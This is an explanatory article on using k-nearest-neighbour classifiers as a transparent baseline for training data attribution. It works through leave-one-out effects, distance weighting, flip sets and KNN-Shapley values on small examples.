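# Nearest-neighbour models as a baseline for training data attribution

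## What it means to trace a prediction to training examples

Training data attribution scores each example in a model's training set for its contribution to the model's predictions or performance. It grew out of the study of outliers in linear regression, where statisticians wanted to know which single observation had shifted a fitted line. People now use it to debug classifiers, clean data sets and look for examples that an attacker has planted. Attribution is easy for some models. A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) model predicts by taking a vote among a few stored training examples, so anyone can see which examples produced a prediction. This can't be read directly from a neural network, so most research in the field tries to estimate each example's influence.

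Suppose a classifier that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable gives the wrong label to a favourable review that begins "I expected to hate this, and I was wrong". The developer wants to find the training reviews responsible for the mistake. An annotator may have mislabelled several similar reviews, in which case the developer should correct the labels. Or the training set may contain almost no favourable reviews that open with a complaint, in which case the developer needs more data instead.

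The misread review is the *query*, the input whose prediction the developer wants explained. An *attribution score* is a number assigned to a pair of a training example and a query, so the same training review can score high for one query and zero for another. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey of the field, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), describes the aim as dividing credit and blame for a model's behaviour among its training examples. The developer chooses which behaviour to explain. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) allows the loss on the query (a number that grows with the model's error), the prediction itself, or any other quantity computed from the model that suits the task. Computing a loss requires the query's true label, so a developer who does not know that label has to use the prediction instead.

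The oldest and plainest score is the *leave-one-out effect*: the change in a model's output when one training example is removed and the model is refitted. With the loss as the output, the developer trains the model on everything and notes its loss on the query, then deletes example i, trains again from scratch, and notes the loss again:

leave-one-out effect of i = (loss on the query without i) − (loss on the query with i)

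A positive value means the training example was helping, because removing it raised the loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd call such examples proponents and those with negative values opponents. The developer in the example is looking for opponents.

### Two questions in one word

Calling a training review "responsible" for a prediction can mean either that the model treats the review as similar to the query or that removing the review would change the prediction. The two sets of reviews often overlap, but they are not guaranteed to match.

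Suppose the training set contains twenty near-copies of the query review, all wrongly marked unfavourable. If the developer deletes one copy, the other nineteen still push the prediction towards unfavourable, so the leave-one-out effect of each copy is close to zero. Deleting all twenty may well flip the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the effect of a coherent group of examples often exceeds the sum of its members' separate effects. Picking the examples with the top M scores takes little compute, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* points out, but it ignores every interaction between them. One response is to average an example's contribution over all subsets of the data, which gives its Shapley value.

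In regression, the opposite can happen, and a training example can have a large effect on a prediction without being especially similar to the query. Hammoudeh and Lowd reproduce a textbook picture in which the data follow the line y = 2x, apart from one outlier at x = 5, y = 1.2. A least-squares line fitted to all the points predicts every one of them poorly, so the outlier changes the predictions even for queries far from it. A single outlier can shift the parameters of a least-squares model arbitrarily far.

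Which question matters depends on what the developer plans to do. A developer who wants to see precedents for a decision and judge whether they are sensible needs the similar examples. Before deleting data and retraining, the developer needs to know the effects of removal, and a list of similar examples can substitute only if there is evidence that it predicts those effects.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

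The k-NN rule for classification takes the k training examples closest to the query and gives the query whichever label most of them carry. For regression, where the thing to predict is a number, the rule averages. If y₁ to yₖ are the values attached to the k nearest examples, the prediction is

ŷ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ) / k

The two versions compute the same average when there are two classes, coded 0 and 1. The average is then the share of neighbours in class 1, and the classifier predicts 1 when that share is at least one half. Ties cannot occur if k is odd.

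The nearest-neighbour rule comes from *Nonparametric Discrimination* (Fix and Hodges, 1951), a February 1951 report for the US Air Force School of Aviation Medicine. Fix and Hodges wanted to decide which of two populations a new observation belonged to, given a sample from each. The usual methods assumed a form for the two distributions, typically normal with equal covariances, and Fix and Hodges warned that these methods could give very bad results where the assumption failed. They assumed no such form. They first counted how many points of each sample fell in a small region around the new observation, but the size of the region was hard to choose, because a region that was too small contained hardly any points and one that was too large no longer described the neighbourhood. They therefore chose a number k in advance and let the region grow until it held k points from the two samples combined.

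Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, studied the case k = 1, in which the query takes the label of its nearest neighbour. They proved that, with unlimited data, this rule's probability of error is at most twice the lowest that any classifier could achieve. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, wrote that in this sense the nearest neighbour contains half the classification information in an infinite sample. The result holds in the limit, and real data sets can be far from it.

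Anyone who uses the rule has to settle k, a distance, and a representation of the inputs over which to measure it.

Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describe a trade-off in choosing k. A larger k averages over more examples, so the noise in individual labels tends to cancel, but the added examples resemble the query less. In regression, for a fixed k and unlimited data, the expected squared error tends to (1 + 1/k) times the best achievable, which is twice the best for k = 1 and 1.1 times the best for k = 10. Developers have to compare values of k on held-out data, because every training example is its own nearest neighbour and k = 1 therefore always appears perfect on the training data. For attribution, k also determines how many training examples contribute to each prediction.

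Distance is usually the straight-line distance between examples' feature values, so it depends on the units of each feature. If a weight is recorded in grams instead of kilograms, it can dominate the other features and change which training examples are the nearest neighbours. The prediction is then attributed to different examples, even though the underlying data are the same.

### Why distance needs an embedding

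Straight-line distance may work for a table with a few well-scaled columns, but it mostly doesn't work for photographs and text. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes many of its pixel values, though a person would hardly notice the difference. In text, phrases with similar meanings can have little wording in common; "a superb film" and "this picture is a triumph" share only the word "a". Adding one word can also reverse a meaning, as in "good" and "not good". If we chose neighbours by counting shared words, the developer's misread review would be matched with other reviews that contain "hate" and "wrong", most of them hostile.

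Having many features causes a separate problem. The Carnegie Mellon University notes show that, with n training points and p features, the typical distance from a query to its nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/p), so halving that distance takes 2^p times as many points. With two features, that is four times the data. A colour photograph 32 pixels square has 3,072 features, and 2^3072 has more than nine hundred digits. This figure overstates the difficulty, because the derivation assumes that the data spread through all p dimensions, which photographs do not, but close neighbours do become harder to find as features are added. *WaKA* (Mesana, Bénesse and colleagues, 2024), a study of attribution for k-NN models, notes that in high dimensions the distances between points become nearly identical, so calling one point the nearest means little.

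They use the standard remedy, which is to have a neural network learn a better description of each input and then run k-NN on those descriptions. A network turns its input into a series of vectors, one per layer. The input's *embedding* is the vector at a chosen layer, usually one near the output. Because training has pushed the network to separate the classes, inputs that it handles alike tend to have embeddings close together. In a good embedding, the two admiring sentences above would be neighbours even though they share no words.

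With a learned embedding, the votes can still be read, but the effect of deleting an example from the store is exact only while the embedding stays fixed. If the network learned its embedding from the same film reviews, each review influenced the prediction through its vote and also by helping, in a small way, to determine where all the other reviews lie. The k-NN calculation leaves out this second influence.

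### Stored examples and fitted parameters

A k-NN model has hardly any training stage. The Carnegie Mellon University notes describe an R package for nearest neighbours that returns no model object, because there is little to store beyond the data set. The computation happens when a query arrives. Refitting without a given training example therefore only requires removing its row and taking the vote again, so the leave-one-out effect takes very little computation to find.

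Training a neural network involves passing over the examples in small batches and, after each batch, slightly adjusting the network's millions or billions of parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The examples can be discarded after training. Each review changes many parameters slightly, but these changes are mixed with those from all the other reviews, and each step starts from the parameters that earlier steps produced. No part of the finished network therefore corresponds to review 4,817 alone. The direct way to learn what the network would have done without that review is to train another network without it. Doing this for every example in a data set of n examples takes n + 1 trainings, including the original.

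Even this understates the computation needed, because training is random. The initial parameters and the order of the examples vary from run to run, so two networks trained on identical data can give different predictions for the same query. The effect of deleting one example is usually small compared with that variation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore defines the leave-one-out effect as an average over the randomness of training, and notes that a stable estimate may take an extremely large number of runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate that the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

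To measure the leave-one-out effects of just 50 training examples, *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT2-small, a language model that is tiny by current standards, 2,550 times. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on the full data and 50 more that each left out a different one of those examples, keeping the initial parameters and the order of the data the same within a seed. Applying the same design to every example in a training set of one million would take about 50 million training runs.

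Randomness also makes the question ambiguous. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) observe in *MAGIC* that most attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave, on average, if the data had been different. The developer, however, is asking about the particular model that misread the review. Ilyas and Engstrom make that question answerable by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that only the choice of data can change the result. A k-NN model with a fixed embedding and tie-breaking rule doesn't need this step, because the same data always give the same prediction.

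For networks, the practical approach is to estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Influence functions, the best-known method, estimate how a trained model's output would change if one training example were weighted slightly more or less. Ilyas and Engstrom say that for large neural networks, estimates from existing methods other than their own often correlate only weakly with the results of retraining. This is a good reason to want a baseline whose answers can be checked by hand.

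### Six training points

Six data points are enough for such a check. They lie at distances 1 to 6 from the query, and their labels alternate. The query's true label is A, and k = 3.

| Distance from the query | Label | Votes when k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes |
| 2 | B | yes |
| 3 | A | yes |
| 4 | B | no |
| 5 | A | no |
| 6 | B | no |

The three nearest points are labelled A, B and A, so the model correctly predicts A by two votes to one. Mesana and colleagues define the loss of a k-NN model as the fraction of the k neighbours whose label differs from the true label. Here the loss is 1/3.

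Even in this small case, an example's similarity doesn't determine the effect of removing it. The point at distance 2 is the second most similar example in the data and votes for the wrong label, yet its leave-one-out effect is exactly zero. If a developer deletes it hoping to reduce the loss, the point at distance 4, which is also a B, takes its place. The vote is still two to one, and the loss is still 1/3.

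## How a k-NN prediction divides among its neighbours, and the case for using it

In the six-point example, label A receives two-thirds of the vote and label B one-third. The points at distances 1, 2 and 3 each contribute a third, and the other points contribute nothing. The strongest reason to use k-NN as an interpretable model is that it makes its prediction by adding up these contributions, so nobody has to estimate them.

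In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease argue for classifiers that run k-NN on a language model's embeddings because their explanations are *faithful*, meaning that they name what the model really used to reach its prediction. When a method explains a finished model from the outside, its faithfulness has to be checked. A k-NN model's neighbours are a faithful explanation by construction, since the model took its vote among them and used no other labels. This guarantee covers only the k-NN model's predictions, which can differ from those of the network that supplied the embeddings.

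Shortening the list of neighbours can still make the explanation misleading. If k is 50, few people will read all 50 reviews, but the majority label among the nearest five may differ from the majority among all 50. Su and colleagues suggest choosing the few near neighbours to show so that their majority label matches the prediction. Even then, the list can misrepresent how close the vote was, because five reviews that split three to two could represent a vote of 26 to 24 or 48 to 2. The developer should at least print the full count beside the list.

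### Equal votes and votes that fall with distance

For any one class, the k-NN prediction is a weighted sum over all n training examples:

f = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here yᵢ is 1 if example i has that class label and 0 if it does not. The weight wᵢ is 1/k for the k nearest examples and 0 for all others, so f is the share of the vote that the class receives. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao et al., 2019) treats this share as the model's probability for the label. In regression, yᵢ is the example's numeric label, and f is the average of the neighbours' labels. In both cases, example i contributes wᵢyᵢ, and the contributions add up exactly to the prediction. In classification, a neighbour with a different label contributes zero, but it takes a vote that another example could have had.

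Equal weights have an odd consequence. The k-th neighbour counts as much as the nearest one, while the neighbour just behind it counts for nothing. Many versions of k-NN therefore let the weights fall with distance. In the Nadaraya-Watson form, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1964, the weight of example i is

wᵢ = κ(query, i) / [κ(query, 1) + κ(query, 2) + … + κ(query, n)]

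where κ is a measure of similarity that is never negative and is larger for closer examples. Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, set κ to exp(−d/τ). Here d is the distance between the two embeddings, and τ is a number that controls how quickly the weights fall. On the six-point data with τ = 1, the nearest point gets 63% of the total weight and the farthest gets 0.4%. With τ = 3, the nearest point's share drops to 33%.

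Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to one, but it also makes each example's share depend on all the other examples in the data set. If the developer deletes the point at distance 2, the nearest point's share rises from 63% to 83%, even though that point is still the same distance from the query.

Wang and Sabuncu also measured how this transparency affects accuracy. They replaced the last layer of an image network with the weighted vote and trained the network with the vote in place. With the whole training set included in the vote, a ResNet-18 network misclassified 27.6% of the images in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, compared with 26.9% for the same network with an ordinary last layer. The vote was also slightly worse on dog breeds (38.1% against 37.4%), but it was better on birds and flowers, and much better on aircraft (39.9% against 49.4%). Each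 prediction on the bird photographs took about twice as long with the vote. These are small networks with high error rates, so the results don't show how the vote would compare in a stronger network, but they do show that a prediction can be readable without being much less accurate.

### The exact effect of removing a point

Deleting a training point from an equal-weight k-NN model has one of two results. If the point lies outside the k nearest, the vote stays the same. If it lies among them, its vote disappears and neighbour k + 1 joins the vote. Let cᵢ be 1 if the i-th nearest point has the query's true label and 0 if it does not. The share of the vote that goes to the correct label then changes by the difference between the departing vote and the arriving one:

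leave-one-out effect of point i = (cᵢ − cₖ₊₁) / k if i is at most k, and 0 otherwise

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2019) state this as a lemma in *Scalability vs. Utility*. The lemma agrees with the earlier definition in terms of loss, because the k-NN loss is one minus the correct label's share. In regression, the same reasoning gives (yᵢ − yₖ₊₁)/k as the change in the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd say that computing all n effects takes on the order of n log n time, the time needed to sort the training points by distance.

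In the six-point data, neighbour 4 is a B, so c₄ = 0. The points at distances 1 and 3 each score (1 − 0)/3 = 1/3. The point at distance 2 scores (0 − 0)/3 = 0. The points outside the vote also score 0.

The formula subtracts the same number, cₖ₊₁, in every effect for a given query, so the non-zero effects all have the same sign. If neighbour k + 1 has the wrong label, the correctly labelled neighbours score 1/k and the wrongly labelled ones score zero. If it has the right label, the wrongly labelled neighbours score −1/k and the correctly labelled ones score zero. A developer who looks for harmful reviews may therefore find none for a query because review k + 1 also has the wrong label. The effects add up to the correct label's share minus cₖ₊₁, so unlike the votes, they need not add up to the prediction.

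With distance weights, no single point takes the place of the deleted one. The remaining points all gain weight in proportion. Wang and Sabuncu give the new share as (f − wᵢcᵢ)/(1 − wᵢ), where f is now the correct label's share before the deletion. Subtracting this from f gives

leave-one-out effect of point i = wᵢ(cᵢ − f) / (1 − wᵢ)

The effect depends on the point's weight and on how far its label is from the current prediction. The table compares the two rules on the six points, where the true label is A. The distance weights use τ = 1.

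| Distance | Label | Weight, k = 3 | Effect, k = 3 | Distance weight | Effect with distance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.333 | +0.333 | 0.634 | +0.465 |
| 2 | B | 0.333 | 0 | 0.233 | −0.222 |
| 3 | A | 0.333 | +0.333 | 0.086 | +0.025 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 0 | 0.032 | −0.024 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 0 | 0.012 | +0.003 |
| 6 | B | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | −0.003 |

Under distance weights, the B at distance 2 gets the negative score that one might expect from a near neighbour with the wrong label. The two A points in the vote also no longer have equal scores. The two columns of effects differ because they describe different models, and each column is exact for its model.

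Wang and Sabuncu use the change in loss instead of the change in share, and sort training images into helpful and harmful ones for a given query. For a photograph of a beagle, the most helpful images were similar-looking beagles, and the harmful ones included other hounds, such as redbones. Unlike the votes, any score based on the loss requires the query's true label.

### When every effect is zero

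Suppose the six points, in order of distance, have the labels A, A, A, A, B, B. With k = 3, the three nearest points all vote for A. Deleting any one of them brings in the fourth A, so the deleted point's effect is (1 − 1)/3 = 0. Deleting any other point also has no effect, so every leave-one-out effect in the data set is zero, even though the vote for A is unanimous.

Weighting neighbours by distance only partly solves this problem. The nearest point has 63% of the weight, but the other A points have nearly all the rest, so deleting the nearest point lowers A's share by less than three percentage points.

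Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, show the same thing on a small two-dimensional data set with k = 5. They used accuracy as the output, so a point had a non-zero effect only if deleting it changed whether the model classified the query correctly. Three training points had non-zero effects, but none did after the researchers duplicated every point.

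Copying the data doesn't always reduce the scores to zero. If we double the original six points and keep k = 3, the voters are both copies of the nearest A and one copy of the B at distance 2, and the next nearest point is the other copy of that B. Deleting one copy of the A gives B the majority, so each copy of the A still scores 1/3. The zeros occur when the point that replaces a deleted voter has the same label, which depends on k and on the order of the labels.

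A score of zero can therefore mean either that a point is irrelevant or that it has a substitute. Jia, Wu and colleagues prove a related limit on how well leave-one-out scores predict a point's usefulness when it is combined with a random set of other points, rather than with this particular data set. They can guarantee that two points with different scores are ranked correctly only if both are among the k nearest. Averaging over subsets, as the Shapley value does, helps because many subsets lack the substitute.

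### Removing enough points to flip the vote

Another way to handle redundancy is to delete several training points at once and count how many it takes to change the prediction. A group of points whose removal changes the prediction is called a *flip set*. Someone who wants to contest a decision would naturally look for one, and Su and colleagues searched for flip sets for the predictions of k-NN classifiers built on language models.

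Su and colleagues' procedure for k-NN lists the training points whose label matches the prediction, nearest first. It deletes the first point on the list, retakes the vote among the k nearest points that remain, and continues down the list until the prediction changes. No step requires training. They don't claim that the sets of deleted points are the smallest possible, but one can show with a short argument that they are when there are two classes, equal weights and an odd k.

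Suppose the model predicts A. B needs t = (k + 1)/2 votes to win, so the t-th nearest B point must be among the k nearest points. Let r be that point's current rank by distance. Deleting an A point ranked ahead of it moves it up one place, and no other deletion brings B closer to winning. The smallest flip set therefore contains r − k points, provided the data include at least t points labelled B. The procedure deletes the nearest A points first, so it finds a flip set of exactly this size.

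In the original six points, B needs two votes and the second-nearest B has rank 4, so the smallest flip set has 4 − 3 = 1 point. Deleting the nearest point leaves B, A and B as the three voters, which changes the prediction to B. Deleting the point at distance 3 also works, so the smallest flip set need not be unique. With the labels A, A, A, A, B, B, the second-nearest B has rank 6, and the developer must delete three points to change the prediction. The flip set sizes of 1 and 3 reflect the difference between the two data sets, whereas the leave-one-out effects in the second were all zero.

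The same calculation applies to the film reviews from the earlier example, where twenty near-copies of the misread review all had the wrong label. If those copies are the twenty nearest neighbours, the reviews just behind them are favourable, and k = 5, then the third favourable review has rank 23, so the developer has to delete 18 of the copies to correct the prediction. Su and colleagues note that a large flip set can be a sign of a robust prediction, because many rows must be removed to change it. Here, though, the flip set is large because one mistake was repeated twenty times. The size of a flip set doesn't measure how much independent evidence its rows contain.

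When neighbours are weighted by distance, the developer deletes the highest-weighted points with the predicted label until the other label has the larger total weight. In the six-point example, deleting the nearest point is again enough to change the prediction, because it lowers A's share of the weight from 73% to 27%. Deleting the point at distance 3 instead is no longer enough.

### Ties and the choice of k

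How exact these results are depends on settings the developer has to choose. The next table shows the results of the leave-one-out formula on the original six points for different values of k.

| k | Votes for A and B | Points with a non-zero effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | distance 1: +1 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | distance 2: −1/2 |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | distances 1 and 3: +1/3 each |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | distances 2 and 4: −1/4 each |
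| 5 | 3 and 2 | distances 1, 3 and 5: +1/5 each |

Changing k from 3 to 4 replaces a list of two helpful points with a list of two harmful ones, though the data and the query are the same. The alternating labels make this example extreme, but in general the sign of the effects depends on the label of neighbour k + 1, and changing k changes which point that is.

Accuracy may not help much in choosing k. In early experiments, Su and colleagues found that values of k from 1 to 9 gave fairly similar results, and they settled on 5. But a model with k = 1 attributes each prediction to one training example and a model with k = 9 to nine, so two models with about the same accuracy can give quite different explanations. It is therefore worth checking whether the neighbours that matter to a decision still matter when k changes a little.

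For regression, comparing values of k takes little compute. A fair test has to leave each training example out of its own prediction, and *Fast Computation of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for k-NN Regression* (2024) shows how to do this without deleting any examples. The developer averages the values of the k + 1 nearest examples, including the example itself, multiplies by (k + 1)/k, and subtracts the example's own value divided by k. If the example's value is 9 and its three nearest neighbours have the values 4, 5 and 6, the average of all four is 6, and the formula gives 6 × 4/3 − 9/3 = 5, the average of the three neighbours alone.

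How ties are handled matters when the output is the predicted label instead of the share. Zhang and colleagues count a tie as a wrong prediction. Under that rule, the model is wrong on the six points with k = 4, and deleting either of the B points at distances 2 and 4 makes it right. If a tie goes to the label of the nearest neighbour instead, the model is right, and only deleting that neighbour, an A point, makes it wrong. The tie rule therefore changes which deletions affect the predicted label. The share is one-half under both rules, which is a good reason to use it for attribution.

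Two training points can also be equally far from the query when only one place is left among the k neighbours. If their labels differ, the prediction and its attribution may depend on something as arbitrary as their order in the file. Weighting every training point by distance alone avoids this, because points at equal distances get equal weights.

### Why those points were near

We can see from the votes which examples produced a prediction, but not why the distance placed them near the query. With a learned embedding, the reason lies in the network that computed it, and the neighbours offer only clues. Wang and Sabuncu describe a photograph of a barbeton daisy that their model misclassified as a sunflower. The images with the most weight were sunflowers, and the helpful daisies differed in colour from the query. They conclude that the model was relying on colour and shape, which is a sensible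 inference from the pictures but lacks the exactness of the weights.

How a network learned its embedding also affects which examples get a vote. Wang and Sabuncu looked at the ten nearest training images for each query, and more of these belonged to the query's own class when the network had been trained with the weighted vote than when it had an ordinary last layer. Su and colleagues acknowledge that neighbours can look irrelevant to a reader, because people may not see the resemblance that the distance measures. They had not yet tested their explanations with users.

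For the misread film review, the developer might find that all five neighbours are hostile reviews that open with a complaint. They may be near the query because of the complaint, or because of a similar length, genre or turn of phrase. To find out, the developer could rewrite only the opening of the query and see whether the neighbours change.

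## Scoring every training point with Shapley values

A leave-one-out effect measures what a training point contributes when the rest of the data set is present, so a substitute can hide the point's effect. The *Shapley value* is the average change in a model's performance when the point joins a subset of the other training points, taken over every possible subset. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, trace its use for training data to work from 2019 that treated each training point as a player.

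One use for these scores is deciding how much to pay people for their data. Jia and colleagues describe a clinical trial at Stanford Hospital in which patients upload encrypted medical records, a buyer trains a model on some of them, and the buyer's money is divided among the patients. The developer can use the same calculation to find out which film reviews are worth having.

### An average over all subsets

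The calculation starts from a *utility* v(S), a number for how well a model performs when it has only the subset S to learn from. For a k-NN classifier and one query, Jia and colleagues count the points with the query's true label among the k nearest points of S and divide by k. On the full data, this is the correct label's share of the vote, which is 2/3 in the six-point example with k = 3. On the empty set it is zero. The Shapley value of point i among n points is

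sᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out point i. |S| is the number of points in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of these subsets that have that size. The formula therefore averages point i's contribution over the subsets of each size, then averages those results over all sizes.

A training set can be built by adding points one at a time, in any order. A point's Shapley value is the change in utility when it is added, averaged over all orders.

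This is the only formula that satisfies four conditions. The scores must add up to the utility of the full data minus the utility of the empty set (*efficiency*). Two points that make the same difference to every subset must score the same (*symmetry*), and a point that makes no difference to any subset must score zero (*null player*). The scores for a sum of two utilities must be the sums of the scores for each utility (*linearity*). Leave-one-out effects violate efficiency. With the labels A, A, A, A, B, B, they are all zero, although the utility is 1. Because of linearity, a developer who cares about 500 held-out reviews can compute the scores for one review at a time and average them.

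For most models, evaluating the formula takes far too much computation. A data set of n points has 2ⁿ subsets, and finding v(S) for a neural network means training the network on S. Thirty film reviews would take more than a billion trainings. Researchers usually sample random orders of arrival instead and average the results. Suppose the utility is accuracy and the developer wants all the scores for 1,000 reviews to within 0.01, with 90% confidence. By the bound that Jia and colleagues quote for this method, about 198,000 orders are enough, and each order takes 1,000 trainings. The bound allows for the worst case, so fewer orders may be enough. But the scores add up to at most 1, so they average at most 0.001, and an error of 0.01 could still be larger than most of them.

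### The shortcut for k-NN

Jia and colleagues showed that a k-NN classifier with equal votes needs none of this work. Number the points from 1, the nearest to the query, to n, the farthest, and assume that n is at least k. As before, cᵢ is 1 if point i has the query's true label and 0 if it does not. Then

sₙ = cₙ / n

sᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ + [(cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁) / k] × [min(k, i) / i]

The calculation starts at the farthest training point and moves inwards, and the score changes only between consecutive points when one has a correct label and the other has a wrong one.

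Both lines follow from the random order of arrival. The farthest point gets a vote only if it is among the first k points to arrive, because otherwise k nearer points already have all the votes. This happens with probability k/n and the vote is worth cₙ/k, so the point receives cₙ/n on average.

The second line comes from comparing what points i and i + 1 would each contribute at the same place in the order of arrival. No other point lies between them in distance, so either both would get a vote or neither would, and both would push out the same neighbour. If they would get a vote, their contributions differ by (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/k. If k nearer points have already arrived, both contribute nothing. The factor min(k, i)/i is the chance that fewer than k nearer points have arrived, which is the chance that point i comes among the first k of the i nearest points in a random order. The chance is 1 when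 i is at most k, and 3/5 when i = 5 and k = 3.

The table shows the recursion for the six points, with k = 3 and A as the true label. Each step is the amount the recursion adds to the score of the next point out.

| Distance | Label | Leave-one-out effect | Step | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +0.333 | +1/3 | 0.283 |
| 2 | B | 0 | −1/3 | −0.05 |
| 3 | A | +0.333 | +1/3 | 0.283 |
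| 4 | B | 0 | −1/3 × 3/4 | −0.05 |
| 5 | A | 0 | +1/3 × 3/5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | B | 0 | start | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to 2/3, the utility of the full data. The point at distance 5 has no vote, so deleting it changes nothing, but it still scores 0.2. This is because in 3 orders out of 5 it is added before all the voting places are filled, and it then adds one vote for A. The point at distance 4 scores slightly below zero because in 3 orders out of 20 it replaces the A at distance 5 as a voter.

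The votes explain one prediction by one model, whereas the fifth point's Shapley value of 0.2 describes what that point would do for models trained on less data, most of which nobody will ever build. A developer who wants to know why the model classified a review as it did should therefore look at the votes, and use the Shapley values to judge how useful the data are.

### What the average adds to leave-one-out

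If we add up the steps from point k + 1 inwards, we get a simple relation between the two kinds of score. For each of the k voters,

Shapley value = leave-one-out effect + Shapley value of point k + 1

The Shapley value shifts every voter's effect by the same amount, which is the score of the point that would replace any one of them. In the table, that is point 4, which scores −0.05, so the effects 1/3, 0 and 1/3 become 0.283, −0.05 and 0.283. Both methods therefore always rank the voters in the same order for a single query. The Shapley value also gives scores to the points outside the vote.

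The shift deals with redundancy. With the labels A, A, A, A, B, B, the fourth A has a Shapley value of 1/4, so all four A points score 1/4 instead of zero.

Shapley values also identify the twenty near-copies of the misread review. Suppose the training set has 1,000 reviews, the twenty wrongly labelled copies are the nearest, and the rest alternate between favourable and unfavourable in order of distance, starting with a favourable one. With k = 5, each copy has a Shapley value of about −0.025, for a total of about −0.5, so the developer would find the copies at the bottom of the list.

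The Shapley scores for points outside the vote matter most when the developer averages over many queries, because any one training review is outside the vote for nearly all of them and leave-one-out scores it zero for each of those queries.

The recursion gives consecutive points that share a label the same score, however much their distances from the test point differ, because every neighbour's vote counts equally. For example, the nearest A and the fourth nearest both score 1/4. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

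### Cost on large data sets

For each query, the recursion sorts the training points by distance and then makes one pass through the sorted list. The sort takes on the order of n log n steps and is the same one the leave-one-out effects need. On a server, with k = 1, Jia and colleagues measured 0.78 seconds per query for 60,000 images, 11 seconds for about a million, and 203 seconds for 10 million. Running 10,000 queries against the million images would take about 31 hours on that machine if run one at a time, but the queries are independent and can run in parallel. Current software is similarly fast. *Data Valuation with Nearest Neighbor Explainers*, a tutorial for the Python library shapiq, reports 0.18 seconds per query for 100,000 points with five features.

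A developer who can tolerate some error doesn't need the whole list. Once i reaches k, the two k's in the recursion cancel, and each step is plus or minus 1/i. The steps alternate in sign and get smaller with distance, so no point at rank i or beyond can have a score larger than 1/i in magnitude. Jia and colleagues therefore find only the nearest max(k, 1/ε) points, where ε is the acceptable error. They set the score of the last of these, and of everything beyond it, to zero, and run the recursion from there towards the nearest point. The differences between the remaining scores are exact, so those points are ranked correctly.

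Cutting the list too short loses the benefit of averaging. If the developer sets the score of point k + 1 to zero, the relation above reduces every voter's Shapley value to its leave-one-out effect. On the six points, this happens at an error of 0.25.

Jia and colleagues used locality-sensitive hashing to find the nearest points without sorting all of them. This method gives each embedding a set of short codes that nearby embeddings are likely to share. With an error of 0.1, it cut the time for 10 million images from 203 to 44 seconds per query. At that error and k = 1, only about ten of the 10 million points get a nonzero score for any one query. According to Wang and Jia's analysis, preparing the codes takes so long that the method saves time overall only when queries far outnumber training points.

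### Other utilities and other voting rules

Oddly, Jia and colleagues' utility divides by k even when the subset has fewer than k points. With k = 3, a model that stores one correctly labelled example has a utility of only 1/3, although it predicts the right label with certainty. A model that stores one wrongly labelled example has a utility of zero, the same as a model with no data, so the utility does not reflect the harm that example does.

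Wang and Jia divide by the number of points that actually vote, and they give the empty set the accuracy of a random guess, which is 1/2 for two classes. Their recursion is longer but takes time of the same order. On the six points, it leaves the A scores at 0.283, 0.283 and 0.2 and lowers each B score by 1/6, to −0.217, −0.217 and −0.167. The farthest B, which used to score zero, now counts as harmful. The scores add up to 1/6, which is the full model's 2/3 minus the 1/2 for a random guess. In Wang and Jia's tests, the new scores also detected wrong labels better on most data sets.

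Another repair addresses privacy. One patient's score depends on everyone else's records, so releasing scores can reveal who else is in the data. In *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built an attack that uses the scores to guess whether a particular record is present. They measured its success by the chance that it ranks a present record above an absent one. That chance ranged from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.77 across nine data sets and eight values of k.

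The standard defence, differential privacy, adds random noise large enough to hide any one record. For KNN-Shapley, a single record can shift another's score by much more than the typical size of a score, so the noise would be much larger than the scores themselves. Wang, Zhu and their co-workers instead let every point within a fixed distance of the query vote. A point's score then depends on the rest of the data only through three counts, which are easier to protect. The method doesn't need to sort the points, so its running time grows only in proportion to n. They report that, without noise, the new scores measure data quality about as well as the original ones. However, the new scores are less detailed. Points beyond the fixed distance make no difference, so they score zero, and all the correctly labelled points within it are interchangeable, so they share one score.

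Weighting the votes by distance would separate near points from far ones, but it makes exact scores much harder to compute. With equal votes, adding a point can change the utility by only a few different amounts, so it is enough to count how often each occurs. With weighted votes, the prediction is divided by the neighbours' total weight, which varies from subset to subset, so almost every subset gives a different change. Jia and colleagues' exact method for weighted votes takes on the order of nᵏ steps, which is 10²⁰ for 10,000 points and k = 5.

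Wang, Mittal and Jia (2024), in *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, reduced the running time to the order of n² by changing the problem. They scored only whether the predicted label was right, which depends on the label with the most weight and not on the total, and they rounded the weights to a limited number of levels. Even so, shapiq needs 2.5 seconds per query for just 200 points with weighted votes.

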